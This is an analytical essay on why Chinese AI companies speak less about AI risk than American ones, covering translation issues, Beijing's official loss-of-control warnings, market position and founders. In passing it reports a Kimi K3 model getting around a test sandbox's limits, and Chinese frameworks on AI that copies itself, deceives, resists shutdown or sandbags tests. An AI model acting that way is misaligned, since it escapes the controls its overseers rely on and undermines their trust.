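Translation also exaggerates the differences. The Chinese word *anquan* can mean safety or security, so a promise of AI *anquan* may refer to alignment, protection from hacking or political control of information. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) warns that Chinese and Western ideas of safe AI differ in fundamental ways. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*, the official English translation of the Communist Party's call for AI oversight at a July 2024 meeting used "safety", while translations of some earlier documents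 had used "security". Researchers who rely on English versions could mistake a translator's choice for a change of policy.

### What Beijing says and what it permits

Chinese officials have spoken publicly about losing control of AI, which suggests that Beijing has not banned all discussion of the subject. In 2023 China's ambassador to the United Nations, Zhang Jun, told the Security Council that AI must not become "a runaway wild horse". The remark appears in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) by MIRI, an American research group that fears extinction from AI.

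The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) describes how official warnings then became more specific:

- In September 2024, a framework issued under China's internet regulator said that future AI might obtain outside resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control.
- A year later, the regulator added that this could follow a sudden leap in intelligence, and made "preventing loss of control" part of a governing principle.
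- In May 2026, new guidelines told developers to improve their ability to detect, block and recover from bad behaviour by AI agents.
- In July 2026, President Xi Jinping said AI should "always remain under human control".

A third version of the framework followed in September 2026, covering models that deceive people, resist shutdown or deliberately do badly on tests. In November the Party's theoretical journal, *Qiushi*, warned that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. jacquesthibs quotes the China analyst Matt Sheehan, who considers this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese publication, but adds that some readers may take it as the journal's own opinion.

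Chinese officials have written about losing control of AI in more detail than Wu or most other Chinese executives, so a taboo on the subject cannot explain why those executives are so quiet. Beijing is much less tolerant of calls to slow down. In September 2026 the foreign ministry dismissed Amodei's proposal as "fearmongering", and state media called it a "Cold War playbook", according to *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026). A Chinese executive can probably describe the danger safely, but supporting the American remedy would be riskier. Tang's November comments fit this pattern, since he warned about oversight without asking anyone to stop.

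Peng Zhang did sign in support of a ban on superintelligence, but almost a year before the foreign ministry's reply. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* argues that Chinese intellectuals have considerable leeway while the leadership has not settled on a policy. Tang used some of this leeway in July 2026, when he defended openness while Beijing was considering limits on foreign access to China's best open models.

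Donald Trump also rejected a slowdown in September and called efforts to constrain AI a "sick conspiracy". Altman and Amodei still proposed limits in November, which suggests that not every government decides what its country's executives say. American companies can suffer for annoying a president, but the two men plainly thought they could risk disagreeing with him. There is no comparable case of a Chinese AI executive publicly contradicting Beijing over a slowdown.

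The state also affects Chinese executives in a less dramatic way. DeepSeek helped draft a national standard for the security of generative AI, though it does not mention frontier risks, and Alibaba helped draft compulsory rules on labelling AI-generated content. Executives who expect officials to set the rules and can influence them in private have less reason to give speeches about their own companies' virtue.

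### Followers and open models

Chinese researchers have discussed the commercial explanation. In a conversation translated by the newsletter ChinaTalk, the computer scientist Li Hang agreed with a rule of thumb that the best company will not release its models openly, and neither will the second-best if it wants to compete for first place. Under the same rule, the third and fourth might do so to gain an advantage. If this is right, companies that are behind will usually praise openness and will dislike warnings that could lead governments to restrict it.

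Mistral fits this pattern well. It is behind the leaders, it releases open models, and Mensch accuses large companies of exaggerating existential risk to get rules that would shut out smaller competitors. Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher, takes a similar position and sounds a lot like Zuckerberg, though more pessimistic. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) translates his blog post, which describes a possible future in which a few technology companies control most resources and everyone else gets weak AI. Liu therefore wants the best AI to be open and cheap, and particularly does not want Anthropic to control it.

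Meta is a better test because its country and founder stayed the same while its strategy changed. Zuckerberg was more cautious about open models in 2025, when Meta was moving towards closed ones, than in August 2026, when it returned to open ones. Market position could explain the difference. But Meta had also replaced its AI leadership and come under California's new law, so the effect of its strategy is hard to isolate.

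Alexandr Wang also changed his emphasis when he moved to Meta, where he now leads AI. Before the move, he co-wrote a paper warning that rogue groups could use superintelligence to engineer biological weapons and attack infrastructure. At Meta, he has said that people will not "hire us for the job" of running their personal AI unless the company behaves responsibly. These two statements don't establish that he changed his mind, but the second is very close to Meta's argument that customers will demand safety.

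The commercial explanation does not account well for the companies that warn most. A strong market position may help them keep warning, but it cannot be the reason they started. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, warned about extinction from AI in 2011, when the company was about a year old. Altman said in 2015, the year he co-founded OpenAI, that AI would "probably, most likely" lead to the end of the world. Amodei and his colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021, two years before they had a chatbot to sell.

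A company's market position also fails to explain disagreements inside the company. Sundar Pichai and Hassabis both work for Google, which sells closed models from near the front of the field, yet Hassabis warns about extreme risk far more than Pichai does. Their histories better explain the difference. Hassabis spent years building DeepMind with people who feared AI, while Pichai's background is in browsers and search.

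Z.ai also fits the commercial explanation poorly. It is a follower that releases open models, but its chief executive signed a call for a ban. Followers do benefit when leaders have to stop, but if they have a commercial reason both to dismiss the danger and to demand a ban, market position no longer predicts much about what they will say.

Xu's remark about feeling the risks suggests another test. If Chinese companies are quiet because their AI is less advanced, they should become more worried as it improves. Researchers reported in August 2026 that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had got around the limits of a test sandbox. The DeepSeek paper and Tang's warning about oversight drew public attention that autumn. By December, Thorbecke (2026) was writing in *The AI arms race has a new front* that safety was becoming harder for China's AI industry to treat as a sideshow.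 The timing fits this explanation, but OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face and the American argument that followed were in the news in the same months. Chinese researchers may have been reacting to those events more than to their own models.

### Why China has no Anthropic

Founders seem to explain more about the American companies than culture or market position does. But this doesn't explain why the worried founders all appeared in America or Britain. China has nearly 1,000 large language models, according to Bloomberg Intelligence, but no well-known Chinese developer has made fear of AI central to its identity.

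The two lists of signatories give a rough idea of whether this could be chance. Three of the 11 American companies on the Seoul list (27%) made AI risk part of their identity. If each of the 17 Chinese signatories independently had the same chance of doing so, the probability that none did would be about 0.4%.

But the three companies are closely connected. Musk helped start OpenAI partly as a counterweight to Google and DeepMind, and Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI. If the three count as a single case, the American rate falls to one in nine, and the chance of finding no such company among 17 Chinese ones rises to about 14%. Neither figure is precise, because the lists also include phone companies and others that were never likely to resemble Anthropic. Luck could explain much of the difference, but there are also good reasons to think a company like Anthropic would be harder to start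 in China.

One difference is how early the research community formed. When DeepMind started in 2010, people in America and Britain had been writing about the dangers of superintelligence for about a decade, and some of DeepMind's founders knew them. China now has serious researchers in this field. In early 2024 they were publishing about 15 technical papers a month on frontier AI safety, and the Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes how Chinese AI experts created a national counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. But much of this work came after ChatGPT, too late for the community to found China's main AI companies, which by then either existed already or were busy trying to catch up.

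The Western community included wealthy funders. Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped build Skype and fears extinction from AI, invested early in DeepMind and led Anthropic's first large funding round. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. No Chinese donor has played a similar part. A speaker in ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* thought that wealthy people in China preferred safe investments to risky new technology, though he saw this changing. DeepSeek is an exception, because Liang funded it with his hedge fund's profits. He chose to build the company around open research, though he could also have afforded to build one around alignment.

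Staff mobility is another difference. California refuses to enforce almost all contracts that stop employees from joining a competitor, so Amodei and his colleagues could leave OpenAI and immediately set up a rival. Chinese law lets companies impose such restrictions on senior and specialist staff for up to two years if they pay compensation. This would slow a Chinese group that wanted to leave an AI company over safety, but it wouldn't necessarily stop them. Researchers do move between Chinese companies and between countries. Yao Shunyu, for example, left OpenAI for Tencent in 2025.

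Anthropic's founders also needed the freedom to criticise. Their company's identity depends on the idea that other developers, including their old employer, are not careful enough. A Chinese founder who said this about DeepSeek would be criticising a company that the country's leaders have publicly embraced. A Chinese founder who called for a slowdown would now be agreeing with a proposal that the foreign ministry has condemned. American researchers can go further with little danger from the state. Jacob Coxon, for example, could resign from Anthropic and say publicly that his colleagues feared extinction.

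This pressure is easier to see in 2026 than in the years when a Chinese equivalent of Anthropic might have started. Yao and his colleagues called AI an existential risk in 2023 without any obvious punishment, and Peng Zhang still runs Z.ai after signing a call to ban superintelligence. Chinese founders had some room to speak, at least until the subject became part of China's dispute with the United States. A company that built its identity on such warnings today would have to keep the support of a government that associates them with American attempts to hold China back.
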